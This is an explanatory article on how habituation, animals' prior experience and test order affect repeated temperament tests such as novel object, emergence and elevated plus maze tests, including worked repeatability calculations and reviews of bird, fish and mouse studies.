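# Habituation, prior exposure and order effects in repeated animal temperament tests

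## Why temperament tests are repeated, and what repetition changes

Temperament, also called animal personality, consists of differences in behaviour between individuals of a species that persist over time or across situations. Researchers usually measure it with short tests, many of which record how an animal reacts to something it has never met. Suppose a researcher puts a plastic toy beside a caged bird's food dish and times how long the bird takes to start feeding. The bird takes four minutes. A week later, the researcher repeats the test with the same toy in the same place, and the bird feeds after forty seconds.

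Perhaps the bird was hungrier the second time, or a door slammed during the first test. It may also have learned in the first test that the toy does nothing. In that case the first test changed the bird, and its second score of forty seconds reflects its response to a toy it already knows. Researchers cannot avoid this problem by testing once, because they need at least two scores per animal to show that a difference between animals lasts.

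Scores can fall steeply when a test is repeated. In *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, a study of passerines (perching birds), an experimenter put a feeding dish into each cage, left at once, and timed how long the bird took to touch the food. The 203 birds took an average of 416 seconds on the first day, 89 on the second, 39 on the third and 24 on the fourth. The researchers attributed the drop to habituation, a learned decline in response to a repeated stimulus, in this case the experimenter. After they accounted for test day and species, the birds still showed repeatable individual differences. A large change in the average therefore does not rule out lasting differences between individuals, though it does raise the question of what the later scores measure.

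### The common tests

In a novel object test, a researcher presents an animal with an object it has presumably never encountered and scores how soon it approaches, touches or feeds beside the object. Many versions include a control. In *Coping with Uncertainty*, a study of woodpecker finches, researchers first timed how long each bird took to reach its familiar dish with nothing beside it, and some days later timed it again with a tissue packet next to the dish. Without the control, they could have mistaken a bird with little appetite for one that was afraid of the packet.

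An open field test puts the animal in an open and usually unfamiliar arena, where the researcher records measures such as how far it travels. Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012), in *Animal personality*, point out that an animal placed in the arena with no escape may show mostly fear or anxiety, while one that can enter from a refuge when it likes shows something closer to voluntary exploration. A novel environment test is a variant in which the unfamiliar space, such as a strange room, may also contain things to explore.

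An emergence test measures how long an animal takes to leave a shelter. *Behavioural consistency across metamorphosis in a neotropical poison frog* also measured how long each animal spent in the open and how many times it crossed between the covered and uncovered areas. In a startle test, the researcher frightens the animal, for example with a simulated attack, and times how long it takes to reappear or resume what it was doing.

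Researchers have used several of these tests to measure "boldness", but their results do not always agree. Carter and colleagues describe an experiment in which guppies were given an open field test, an emergence test and a novel object test. Scores on the open field and emergence tests correlated with each other, but neither correlated with scores on the novel object test, so a fish that leaves its shelter quickly may not be one that swims up to strange objects.

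### Why one score cannot show a lasting difference

A single score reflects both what is lasting in the animal and whatever affected the test that day, such as hunger, noise, a minor illness or a timing error. If one bird feeds after one minute and another after five, the difference could come from temperament or from any of these, and a single round of testing cannot separate them, however carefully it is done. If the quick birds are mostly quick again in a second round and the slow birds mostly slow, at least part of the difference has persisted. As Carter and colleagues explain, behavioural ecologists count a behaviour as a personality trait only if it is repeatable.

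Repeatability, written R, is the share of the total variation in scores that is due to lasting differences between individuals. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009), in *The repeatability of behaviour*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

R = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

The variance between individuals measures how far apart the animals' averages are, and the variance within individuals measures how far each animal's scores scatter around its own average. R would be 1 if the animals differed but each got the same score every time, and 0 if they had no lasting differences. *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others* reports a variance in shyness of 0.30 between individuals and 0.90 within them for crickets from a wild population tested in the laboratory, so R = 0.30 / (0.30 +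 0.90) = 0.25.

An R of 0.4 means that 40% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between the animals, and the other 60% from changes within each animal and from measurement error. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues explain in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation* that R is also the expected correlation between two scores from the same animal. If a bird feeds 100 seconds sooner than average in its first test, and nothing about the test or the birds has changed, the best guess is that it will feed about 40 seconds sooner than average in its second, because the rest of its lead is put down to luck or circumstance.

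In theory, repeating a test measures lasting differences between animals more reliably. Averaging k scores per animal leaves the variance between individuals unchanged and divides the variance within individuals by k. If R is 0.4, lasting differences account for about 57% of the variation in two-test averages and about 73% in four-test averages. But this calculation assumes that the scores are interchangeable samples of one fixed quantity, which is a strong assumption for a test of reaction to novelty.

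R is also limited because it describes a group of animals and gives little information about any one of them. Bell and colleagues note that some individuals in a group with a reasonably high R are probably much more consistent than others. Because R is a proportion, it also depends on how varied the group is, so very similar animals can have a low R even if each behaves steadily. Researchers calculate several types of repeatability, which differ in the sources of variation they leave out.

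### How researchers usually retest

Bell and colleagues provide the broadest picture of normal practice, having collected 759 published estimates of repeatability from 114 studies of 98 species. Researchers most commonly measured each animal twice, but a few took as many as 60 measurements per animal, which raised the mean to 4.4. The average repeatability was 0.37.

That average is a poor guide to novelty tests, although it has become a common benchmark and the cricket study above compares its own results with it. More than 60% of the estimates concern courtship (327) or mate preference (148). Only two of the studies fall under exploratory behaviour, one on great tits and one on chaffinches. Bell and colleagues also left out domesticated and zoo animals.

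They also found no relationship between repeatability and the number of times researchers had measured each animal, and advised measuring more animals on fewer occasions. They had thought that extra measurements might raise repeatability by reducing measurement error, or that animals might instead habituate to a test or become sensitised to it (more responsive after exposure). This result needs the same caution, because it comes from comparing different studies, species and behaviours, and most of the data concern mating. It can't show that an animal's fourth test with a strange object measures temperament as well as its first.

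In *Novelty at second glance*, Takola, Krause and colleagues (2021) gathered 254 effect sizes from 113 studies of responses to novel objects. Individual consistency averaged 0.47, somewhat above the general figure, but results varied widely even within a single species, probably in part because samples were small. In *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context*, the time a bird took to approach a novel object had a repeatability (R) of 0.47 in 12 nutcrackers and 0.00 in 11 pinyon jays. The 95% confidence interval for the nutcrackers was 0.08 to 0.69, which spans barely detectable to strong repeatability.

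Researchers often measure each animal only twice because they can't manage more. Using Bell and colleagues' data, Edwards, Winney and colleagues (2013) found in *Do rapid assays predict repeatability in labile (behavioural) traits?* a mean of 5.7 measurements per animal in laboratory studies but 2.4 in the field, where animals are hard to find again. In *Host personality predicts cuckoo egg rejection in Daurian redstarts Phoenicurus auroreus*, researchers tested 43 nesting females with a yellow ping-pong ball near the nest, then tested 27 of them with a red one to estimate repeatability. In *Neophobia and social facilitation in narrow-striped mongooses*, 33 animals took the first novel object test and only 15 took the second, on average about a year later. Some mongooses had disappeared, and others lacked the motivation to approach the test area. If the reluctant animals were also the most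 wary, the retest lost some of the animals that would have widened the range of scores.

### What a second test takes for granted

A retest measures consistency cleanly only if neither the test nor the subject has changed. Nakagawa and colleagues trace the repeatability statistic, R, to engineering, where this is a fair assumption. An engineer who measures a screw's width twice gets two slightly different numbers, and because the screw has not changed, the difference is measurement error. A young bird changes between measurements, so the variation within the bird includes growth, mood and learning as well as error, and R alone does not separate them.

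Most behavioural tests can tolerate some repetition. A researcher can count how often a bird sings on twenty mornings without the counting reducing how much it sings. But in a test of reaction to novelty, showing the bird a new toy once makes that toy less novel the next time. Switching to another toy restores some of the novelty, but the test is no longer the same, since the bird may find a tall red object more alarming than a flat blue one.

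Edwards and colleagues were replying to an experiment on Ward's damselfish by the biologist Peter Biro. He had measured the fish twice a day for seven days, recording how long they took to recover from a startle and how much they moved about the aquarium. Movement became repeatable only after about four observations, and startle scores from before that point did not predict later ones. Biro concluded that researchers need ten or more observations per animal, so that the animals have time to settle. Edwards and colleagues disagreed, arguing that movement measures exploration in an unfamiliar aquarium and general activity in a familiar one, so Biro had measured first one trait and then the other. They added that he had trained some of the fish to retreat from a simulated attack before the study, so habituation may have begun before the first score.

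On both readings, the early and late scores are not interchangeable. The readings differ on which scores to keep, and that choice depends on what the researcher wants to know. It makes sense to wait until the fish have settled when measuring everyday activity. The early scores are the valuable ones for studying reaction to novelty, and further testing in the same tank does not produce more of them.

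The problem extends beyond tests with unfamiliar objects or tanks. Mate preference was among the least repeatable behaviours that Bell and colleagues reviewed. One explanation they suggest is that a female learns from the first test what sort of males are available and adjusts her choice in the next.

### Where the change comes from

A bird's second score can differ from its first because of ordinary variation in hunger and weather, but a researcher also has three separate questions to ask about the bird's experience.

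One is what the bird learned from earlier rounds of the same test. The bird in the opening example had already spent a session with the toy, and the passerines had seen the experimenter come and go without harm. Any such learning happened during the study, at a known time and in a known amount, so it is the easiest of the three to examine.

Another factor is what the bird encountered before the study began, which is harder to account for because researchers seldom have a record of it. *Prior experience of captivity affects behavioural responses to 'novel' environments* notes that personality tests often assume equal novelty for every individual. A wild-caught bird that grew up near a picnic site and one from deep forest may not find a plastic toy equally strange. Time in captivity can also matter. The same paper cites an experiment in which wild-caught chaffinches completed fewer foraging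 trials successfully if they had spent longer in captivity. The woodpecker finches in *Coping with Uncertainty* waited 14 to 47 days between capture and testing. The researchers found no significant difference in waiting time between the two habitats they were comparing, but with 18 birds and medians of 23 and 39.5 days, they could easily have missed a real difference.

Finally, other tests can affect an animal's results. Carter and colleagues recommend at least two tests for each trait, so that researchers can check whether the tests measure the same thing. This sound advice leads to test batteries, in which the same animals take several different tests. A fright in one test may then make an animal warier in the next, which researchers call a carryover effect. The passerine study used such a sequence. On each of the four days, the birds took the feeding-dish test before and after meeting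 a novel object, and the day's shyness score averaged the two feeding-dish tests. In *Persistence associated with extractive foraging explains variation in innovation in Darwin’s finches*, half the birds of each species took a test of feeding beside a novel object before a test of approaching a different object with no food present, and the other half took the two tests in the reverse order. That arrangement keeps one order from affecting every bird's results, although all the birds took a feeding test with no object before either of these tests.

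Keeping the three questions separate is useful because a remedy for one may not address the others. Using a new toy avoids the effects of what the bird learned about the old one, but not the effects of a fright in yesterday's startle test. Shuffling the order of the tests does not correct for a wild bird's unknown past.

Researchers who give personality questionnaires to language models face similar questions. A model's training data may include the published items, and its earlier answers in a conversation can affect its later ones. These mechanisms differ from animal learning, so researchers can use the comparison to decide what to check, but not to predict the results.

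## Habituation and the other changes that repeated testing can cause

The bird that fed sooner beside the toy in its second test had responded less to it, but that alone does not establish habituation. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021) define habituation in *Context-Specific Habituation* as a decline in response that sensory or motor fatigue does not explain, and two scores can show a decline without showing its cause.

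Researchers therefore look for a wider pattern, which Thompson and Spencer set out in 1966 as a list of nine characteristics. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009) describes how a group of habituation researchers met in August 2007 to review the list. They changed only a few items substantially and added a tenth, on long-term habituation.

### The characteristics that matter for retesting

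The first item on the list is the decline in response. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a course handout that paraphrases the 1966 list, says the decline is usually a negative exponential, in which the response drops steeply at first and then levels off. The responses of the passerines in the feeding-dish study declined in roughly this way, with by far the largest drop between the first two days. The 2009 revision of the list, which Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, also allows for a straight-line decline and for a response that rises before it falls.

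If the stimulus is withheld for a while, the response recovers at least partly, which is called spontaneous recovery. This is the usual reason for leaving a gap between tests. But a gap may not be enough, because the tenth characteristic of habituation is that some effects of repetition last for hours, days or weeks. An animal may begin its second session with a weaker response than it began the first, or it may begin just as strongly and then settle faster. In the second case, a score averaged over a ten-minute test would fall even though the animal's first reaction to the object had fully recovered. Each further round of exposure and rest tends to make the decline in response quicker or deeper.

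The length of the gap between tests also affects what kind of habituation develops. More frequent stimulation produces a faster or deeper decline and, once the response has levelled off, a faster recovery. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* states that short intervals produce habituation more quickly than long ones, but that it is less resistant. Five tests in one morning might therefore depress an animal's scores severely that day and much less the following week, while five weekly tests might depress them more slowly but for longer. Spreading tests out helps to avoid the severe short-term drop, but can still lead to the longer-lasting one.

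Repeated testing can also keep changing an animal after its scores have levelled off. Once a response has reached its lowest level, further exposures may continue to delay its recovery. For example, a bird that already feeds the moment the dish arrives can't feed any sooner, so its scores look stable from then on, but the extra tests could still influence how it behaves after a month's rest.

Animals habituate faster to weak stimuli than to intense ones, and their response to a very intense stimulus may not observably decline. Repeated tests with a tissue packet beside a dish and with a simulated predator attack could therefore change an animal's later scores by quite different amounts, even on the same schedule. Habituation also carries over partly to similar stimuli, which makes it harder to choose a second object.

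Finally, a habituated response to the original stimulus can return suddenly after the animal encounters a different, usually strong, stimulus. Researchers call this dishabituation, and the effect weakens if the intervening stimulus is repeated. For example, if a bird has stopped reacting to a toy and someone drops a metal tray outside the aviary just before the next test, the bird may hesitate beside the toy almost as long as it did the first time, even though the toy is still familiar.

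### How a response can rise first and fall later

The dual-process theory that Groves and Thompson (1970) proposed in *Habituation* offers an explanation for much of this pattern. In this theory, a repeated stimulus sets off two processes in the nervous system: habituation, which reduces the response, and sensitisation, which increases it. The observed behaviour is the outcome of both. Their evidence came from the leg-withdrawal reflex of cats with severed spinal cords and the startle response of intact rats to sound. They also cited neural recordings that pointed to a separate neural basis for each process.

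Florida State University's *Dual Process Theory*, a set of course slides, describes habituation as a specific change in the pathway between a stimulus and its response, and sensitisation as a change in general arousal. An animal habituated to a tapping sound responds less to tapping, while one sensitised by it may be jumpy about everything for a time.

The slides treat the observed response as the sum of the two processes. The invented figures below show how this sum can behave in a fish that hides each time someone taps its tank. On the first tap, the fish hides for 10 seconds.

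| Tap | Starting response (seconds) | Change from habituation | Change from sensitisation | Observed hiding time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | −2 | +5 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | −4 | +4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | +2 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | −6 | +1 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |

Habituation grows steadily from the second tap, but the fish hides longer on that tap because sensitisation is briefly stronger. A researcher who stopped after two taps would conclude that repetition makes the fish more fearful. One who compared only the first and third taps would find that the fish hid for 10 seconds both times and might report that nothing had changed, although both habituation and sensitisation had. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that a first test had no effect.

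The same arithmetic may explain the effect of stimulus strength. Intense stimuli produce more sensitisation, which can hide a normal amount of habituation. By the slides' interpretation, an animal that keeps responding to a strong shock may have habituated at least as much as one that has stopped responding to a weak shock.

Adding the effects of the processes gives only an approximation. In Groves and Thompson's summary the processes interact, and Prescott (1998), in *Interactions between Depression and Facilitation within Neural Networks*, revised the theory, arguing that their effects do not always simply add. The table shows why scores can move in either direction, but it is much less useful for predicting how far they will move in a real animal.

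Dishabituation is the most disputed part of the theory. In the dual-process account, the dropped tray temporarily sensitises the bird without undoing its habituation to the toy, so its response to the toy should return to the habituated level once the bird has calmed down. If sensitisation from a loud noise before the sixth tap added 5 seconds of hiding, the fish in the table would hide for 9 seconds instead of 4, with its habituation intact.

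An experiment on crabs fits part of this account. Stahlman (2011) habituated crabs to the sight of a predator until they withdrew less, then played a noise. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels did not significantly restore the response, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels did. This result would be expected if the stronger noise caused more arousal, but that noise was both longer and louder, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of duration and loudness. Stahlman's interpretation also includes distraction, which duration and loudness influence too.

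Evidence from people supports the opposite conclusion. *The mechanism of dishabituation* reports skin conductance, which changes with sweating, in volunteers given a repeated stimulus and then a different one. Their responses declined over ten presentations and recovered after the change, and their general arousal also rose. But the recovery was independent of the rise in arousal, so the researchers argued that the new stimulus had disrupted habituation itself. This finding concerns a mild attention response in humans and may not apply to a frightened bird. Under either account, if an animal scores high on a retest after a disturbance, that does not mean the test has become novel again.

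### Ruling out the other explanations

Muscle fatigue is one of the easier alternatives to check. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell, then gradually stops as the bell keeps ringing. If the cat still turns as readily as ever towards a different stimulus that normally draws an equally large movement, tired neck muscles can't explain why it stopped turning towards the bell.

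Sensory adaptation is a loss of sensitivity in the sense organs, as when a person stops noticing a smell after a few minutes in a room. In the cat's case, the ears would be passing on less of the sound. Researchers can test this directly by recording electrical activity at the first relay in the brain's hearing pathway. If the animal has habituated instead, this activity is unchanged. Dishabituation is a simpler check. If the cat turns towards the bell again after a mouse runs past, it could evidently hear the bell all along.

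*Horse Behavior, Physiology and Emotions during Habituation to a Treadmill* shows how introducing a new stimulus can help distinguish habituation from fatigue outside the laboratory. The horses flared their nostrils less as training with obstacles went on. When the researchers replaced the obstacles with a treadmill, nostril flaring rose above its starting level, and stepping and heart rate before work also increased. Fatigue would not produce a stronger reaction to a new object. But the treadmill may have been more alarming than the obstacles, so the size of the increase is a poor measure of how much the horses had habituated.

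Fatigue and sensory adaptation matter mainly when tests are minutes apart. After a week, an animal's muscles and sense organs have had plenty of time to recover, so the more serious alternatives to habituation involve growth or other kinds of learning.

Repeated testing can also teach an animal that a place is safe. A bird that feeds sooner beside a toy may have lost its fear of the toy, or it may have learned that nothing bad happens in that cage. A researcher can check by presenting the same toy in a different cage, which should already be familiar to the bird because an unfamiliar cage could also make it hesitate. If the bird hesitates again, at least part of what it learned was about the original cage. The researcher can also put a new toy in the original cage, where a bird that relies on the safety of the place should remain fairly calm.

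Whether this is a rival to habituation depends on the theory. Dissegna and colleagues review evidence that habituation can be specific to the surroundings in which it developed. In the model that Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues defend, habituation lasts only because the animal learns about the place. The model divides the brain's representation of a stimulus into many elements. When the stimulus appears, some elements become active, then pass through a resting phase during which they cannot respond again. In the simulations, when the stimulus was repeated soon after the first presentation, many elements were still resting and activity peaked only about half as high. That effect wears off with time, but the animal also learns to associate the stimulus with its surroundings, so returning to the same room puts some of the elements into the resting phase before the stimulus appears.

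If the model is right, leaving a longer gap before a retest removes the short-lived part of habituation, while the part that lasts between sessions depends on using the same surroundings. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues showed by simulation that the model can reproduce all ten characteristics, but they did not try to match any particular experiment's data. Experiments that move animals between rooms are a better test of whether the mechanism produces habituation in animals.

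An animal may learn that being caught, carried and released is safe without learning anything about the test itself. The passerines' growing familiarity with the experimenter was broadly this kind of learning. Researchers sometimes encourage it deliberately. *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, a set of guidelines, recommends habituating animals to harmless procedures such as temperature checks, because calm animals give more representative readings than restrained ones. To measure the effect of handling on a retest, a researcher can catch and carry two groups of animals equally often but give only one group the first test. If the other group's first scores match the tested group's second scores, handling is enough to explain the change.

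Maturation requires a similar control. A young bird may feed faster at twelve weeks than at eight because it has matured, regardless of any tests in between. Researchers can check this by testing other birds for the first time at twelve weeks. If these newcomers feed as quickly as birds taking their second test, age or season explains the improvement. If they are slower, the earlier test probably made the difference. Separating the effects of handling and age requires both a handled and an unhandled group of newcomers, which is a lot of animals for a field study that struggled to find enough for two rounds of testing.

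### When habituation raises a score

Habituation is a decline in response, but whether an animal's score falls or rises as it habituates depends on the measure the researcher uses. The time a bird takes to feed beside an object usually falls as its fear fades. If the researcher converts that time into a boldness score, with faster birds scoring higher, the same change appears as a rise.

Movement is harder to interpret because fear can suppress it. A bird may sit still for several minutes on its first visit to a strange room, then hop from perch to perch on its next. Suppose it would make 60 flights in ten minutes without fear, but fear reduces this to 20. A week later, the bird is less curious about the room and would make only 50 flights without fear, but fear now prevents only 10 of them. It makes 40 flights, so its exploration score has doubled even though its curiosity has declined.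 In great tits, a well-known case, exploration scores rise on a retest.

The opposite can happen if the animal was not very frightened at first. Its movement then depends more on its interest in the place than on fear, and it moves less on each visit as it runs out of things to investigate. A single count of movements combines the two changes. Signs of fear such as freezing or a raised heart rate can help separate them, particularly if these signs decrease as movement increases.

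### The elevated plus maze

One earlier exposure can matter a great deal in the elevated plus maze, which researchers use to measure anxiety in rats and mice. The maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. The animal has reason to explore the whole maze but also to avoid the bright, exposed arms. Researchers usually interpret more time in the open arms as less anxiety.

After a single visit to the maze, rats and mice avoid the open arms more, whereas they would avoid them less if repeated testing simply reduced that anxiety. Benzodiazepines, a class of anti-anxiety drug, also no longer increase the time the animals spend there. File and colleagues were among those who documented these changes, which researchers call one-trial tolerance. The name refers to the drugs' loss of effect, although the cause is an earlier visit to the maze and not an earlier dose.

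Tucker and McCabe (2017), in *Behavior of Male and Female C57BL/6J Mice Is More Consistent with Repeated*, measured the change in behaviour without drugs. They gave 90 mice five visits to a plus maze, each lasting five minutes. Fifty of the mice returned daily and 40 returned weekly. Between the first and fifth visits, the share of time spent in the open arms fell from about 22% to 7% in the daily group and from about 20% to 7% in the weekly group. Between the first and second visits alone, open-arm time dropped by roughly half and distance travelled by about 35%.

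Scores fell similarly under both schedules, which helps to exclude some explanations other than habituation. Tired muscles could not account for a drop that persisted after a week's rest. Maturation is also unlikely to explain it, because the daily group had aged by only one day when its scores first fell. Handling is harder to rule out on this evidence alone, because Tucker and McCabe had no group that was handled but not tested.

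However, they ran a comparison that makes handling a less plausible explanation. Another 78 mice visited an elevated zero maze, a raised ring with two walled and two open sections, in the same room and on the same schedules. These mice spent about 40% of their first visit in the open sections. Between the first and second visits, their open-section time fell by only about 5% of its initial value, and the distance they travelled fell by about 7%. In the daily group, open-section time was significantly lower only on the fifth visit. If mice had merely become used to being carried to a bright room and placed on a platform, the two mazes should have produced more similar changes.

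One explanation for the drop in the plus maze is habituation. The mice had already seen the maze, so they had less reason to explore it, and the fall in distance travelled supports this. Habituation does not explain why mice in the zero maze, which travelled about as far on their first visit, kept exploring much more steadily.

The mice may also have learned the layout. If so, they knew after one visit that the open arms were exposed dead ends and that the walled arms offered shelter, so on the second visit they could go straight to shelter and stay there. Staying in shelter is less attractive in the zero maze, because a mouse has to cross an open section to continue around the ring. This explanation fits the contrast between the mazes, but the mazes also differ in other ways, and Tucker and McCabe did not test what the animals remembered. Their zero maze result may not hold under other conditions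 either. They cite an experiment in which mice of the same strain did avoid the open sections more after 24 hours, in a dimmer maze with transparent walls.

A third explanation is that the second visit provokes a different kind of fear. On this view, a newcomer is uneasy about an unknown place, while a returning mouse avoids a place it has learned to dislike, and benzodiazepines relieve only the first kind of fear. The main reason to take this idea seriously is that the drugs lose their effect on the second visit. But a drug's failure on a second visit is informative only if the drug would have worked on the first, so drug effects are not always a reliable guide to what the maze measures. *Diazepam causes sedative rather than anxiolytic effects in C57BL/6J mice* tested 234 mice of the strain that Tucker and McCabe used and found that no dose of diazepam, a common benzodiazepine, made them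 spend more time in the open arms of a plus maze.

These explanations could all be partly right, and each changes how the same score should be interpreted. If a mouse spends 20 seconds in the open arms on its first visit, it may be anxious, but the same time on its second visit could reflect anxiety, a lack of interest or a good memory of where the walls are. Tucker and McCabe compared group averages, so their figures do not show whether the mice that ventured out most on the first visit also did so on the second. Even if the same mice did, the later ranking could partly reflect differences in memory.

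After a long rest, average scores return to about their original level, at least in rats. Tucker and McCabe cite two studies in which rats tested again after 28 days behaved much as they had the first time. In one of them, though, the benzodiazepine midazolam kept its effect only if the researchers also moved the maze to a different room. The undrugged rats' scores had recovered without the move, so a return to the original average did not guarantee that the test was working as it had the first time.

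Some researchers try to make the change happen before the experiment begins. *Variation in the onset of CO2-induced anxiety in female Sprague Dawley rats* describes a study in which rats visited the plus maze twice in advance, because open-arm behaviour was held to change between the first and second visits but not afterwards. This may give steadier scores for comparing treatments, but every score then comes from a rat that already knows the maze. The drug in that study was midazolam, a benzodiazepine, and one-trial tolerance is supposed to make benzodiazepines ineffective in such rats.

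## What counts as novel, and whether to use the same object twice

Whether a stimulus is novel depends on the individual animal's history. A plus maze is new to a rat on its first visit but not on its third, even though the walls and open arms are the same. A plastic duck that looks strange to the researcher can likewise be new to one bird in an aviary and familiar to the bird in the next cage.

Novelty also comes in degrees. Habituation carries over partly to similar stimuli, so a blue cup is not completely new to a bird that has fed beside a red one. The blue cup may hardly bother a bird that mainly learned the red cup's shape, but it may seem quite new to one that mainly learned the colour. A researcher choosing a second object usually has to guess which feature the bird mainly learned.

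In most tests, an animal also meets several new things at once. Before it sees the object, someone may have carried it to a strange room, shut it in a box and opened a door. In *Validating an updated protocol for the novel object recognition task*, young pigs went through the same procedure on three consecutive days, with a familiar object and a new one each time. They spent the least time investigating objects on the first day. The later increase came from the familiar object, while time with the new one stayed about the same. Researchers use this task to measure memory, and the differences may be partly due to chance, but the results suggest that an unfamiliar procedure can reduce an animal's interest in objects. A low score in a first test may therefore reflect the procedure as well as the object.

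### Exposure before the first test

Many temperament tests come from animal psychology, where the subjects spend their whole lives in captivity and researchers know their histories. Researchers who catch wild animals rarely know what those animals have experienced. Kluen, Rönkä and Thorogood (2022), in *Prior experience of captivity affects behavioural responses to 'novel' environments*, use "gambit of prior experience" to mean the assumption that a test will still detect individual differences when the animals' pasts vary. They could examine it in wild great tits because many of the birds around their Finnish research station had already been in unrelated learning and foraging experiments.

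Of the 53 birds the researchers analysed, 26 had previously spent 2 to 29 days in captivity. None had taken the new tests before. Each bird explored both a room with five artificial trees and a cage with perches on the same day, and the researchers alternated which came first. They counted the bird's hops and flights during its first two minutes of exploring.

Among birds in their first winter, those that had been in captivity before made an estimated eight or nine times as many movements as those that had not. The 95% interval runs from about twice to more than forty times, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Many birds never explored and scored zero, which makes such ratios unstable. Among adults, earlier captivity made almost no difference. The birds' breathing rate in the hand and their reaction to a mirror were also unrelated to earlier captivity.

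One explanation is that young birds had habituated to captivity in general. They had lived in similar plywood boxes and met people before, so a strange room may have stressed them less. The breathing rates do not support this, although a bird's stress when held may differ from its stress in an empty room.

Capture bias could also explain the result, because birds that enter a baited trap again after a spell in captivity may have been bold to begin with. Kluen and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the result, because exploration rose with the number of days a young bird had spent in captivity and was unrelated to how many times it had been caught. Their argument is reasonable, but the birds were not randomly assigned to captivity. A cleaner comparison would be to hold a random half of newly caught birds for two weeks, release the rest at once, and test both groups later.

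Cordery, Jones and Newport (2026), in *Differential captivity and experiential conditions*, show how much animals of one species can differ when their circumstances do. They gave Picasso triggerfish the same tests at two sites. The fish in Oxford came from dealers and had lived in tanks for a long time, some for years. The others were caught by snorkellers around Lizard Island in Australia and had four or five days to settle.

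Ten fish at each site took a novel object test on four consecutive days, with a different object each day. The recently caught fish bit a yellow ball and a stack of Lego bricks five to six times as often as the Oxford fish did. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they bit model coral and plastic seaweed. But the recently caught fish hid for about five times as long when the seaweed was in the tank, so they were more responsive to some objects and warier of others.

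In the emergence test, however, the Oxford fish left a grey box about 35% sooner, which researchers would normally read as a sign of boldness. The fish also took a detour test, in which they had to swim round the side of a clear cylinder to reach the food inside without bumping into the cylinder. Seven of the nine Oxford fish managed this at least once, and none of the nine recently caught fish did. But the researchers later noticed that removing a divider at Oxford had often pushed the fish sideways, which may account for 13 of the 15 successes. On their strictest reading, only one Oxford fish passed, and the difference between the sites disappears.

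This experiment can't isolate the effect of captivity because the groups also differed in origin, transport, earlier training and lighting, and the water at the Australian site was 3 to 6°C warmer. Cordery and colleagues set out to measure the combined effect of all such differences, and did. Their results also suggest that a given history doesn't make an animal consistently bolder or shyer across tests. The same Oxford fish would look bold in the emergence test but uninterested or timid beside the Lego bricks.

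### How unequal histories can pass for temperament

Suppose a researcher tests a group of wild birds twice, without knowing that half of them have been in captivity before. If none of them had, the variance in exploration scores would be 1 between individuals and 3 within them, and repeatability (R) would be 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Now suppose earlier captivity adds 2 points to a bird's score in both tests, whatever its temperament. The experienced birds then average 1 point above the group mean and the others 1 point below it, which adds 1² = 1 to the variance between individuals. The variance within individuals stays at 3, so R rises to 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40.

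The researcher would conclude that the birds had stronger temperaments, and more testing would strengthen that impression. Repeating a test reduces the influence of a bad day but not the influence of a bird's past, which is the same in every session. In averages of four tests, lasting differences would account for about 73% of the variation, and half of that share would come from captivity.

Kluen and colleagues saw this effect in their own data. When they accounted for captivity, repeatability fell to R = 0.12, with an interval from almost zero to 0.34, because differences in experience had added to the differences between birds. Scores in the room and in the cage were also uncorrelated, so there was little sign of a lasting tendency to explore. The two arenas may have measured different things, since the researchers moved birds into the cage by hand but let them enter the room from their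 own boxes.

It's debatable whether an effect of an animal's history is an error. Temperament is defined as lasting differences between animals, whatever their origin. If two weeks in a laboratory changed a young great tit for life, that bird does differ from its neighbours. The effect becomes a problem when a researcher uses the scores to argue that the differences are inherited, or to predict how birds behave in the forest, because captivity may affect only how a bird reacts to boxes, rooms and people.

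Earlier experiences that don't resemble the test can also affect how an animal responds to it. Kluen and colleagues cite an experiment on trout in which bold fish that lost fights became slower to approach a novel object, while shy fish that won became bolder. A researcher who caught those trout later would not know which fish had won.

Where records exist, researchers can include them in the statistical model, as Kluen and colleagues did. But if bold birds are easier to recapture, removing the effect of captivity also removes some of the boldness the researcher wanted to measure. Raising all the animals in the same conditions avoids this problem, but is possible only with captive animals.

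### The same object or a different one

Even if all the animals start with identical histories, the first test adds to their experience. Takola and colleagues describe choosing an object for the next test as a dilemma, because the animals may habituate to the same object, but a different object may itself change their response.

*EthoCRED*, a framework for judging studies of how pollutants affect animal behaviour, includes a question on whether researchers accounted for habituation in repeated tests. An animal may recognise an object it has met before, so its later score may not reflect the same motivation as its first. For example, a bird might feed quickly beside a familiar toy because it is brave or because it remembers the toy.

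Using a new object in the second test makes the results hard to compare with the first, because no two objects are equally frightening. In *Personality traits affect learning performance in dwarf goats (Capra hircus)*, the goats encountered a hanging traffic cone in their first test and a medicine ball 14 days later. If a whole herd approached the ball sooner than the cone, the goats might have become used to being tested, or they might find balls less alarming than cones.

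In Vernouillet and Kelly's *Individual exploratory responses are not repeatable across time or context*, pinyon jays met a different object on each of four days. They took an average of 280 seconds to approach a red cup, 258 to approach a green poker chip, 547 to approach a black bottle and 279 to approach a yellow plastic duck. Habituation can hardly explain why the average rose on the third day and fell again on the fourth. The jays may have found the bottle more alarming, or something else may have unsettled them that day. Because every jay met the objects in the same order, the two explanations can't be separated using these averages.

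The bottle may also have affected how consistent the jays appeared to be. The researchers stopped each test after ten minutes and scored any bird that had not approached as 600 seconds, so the jays' average of 547 means that their scores were bunched near the maximum. This makes it hard to tell which jays were warier, and may partly explain why the repeatability of their approach times was zero. The nutcrackers took about as long to approach the bottle as they had the poker chip, averaging 298 and 312 seconds. Two objects may therefore be well matched for one species but not for another.

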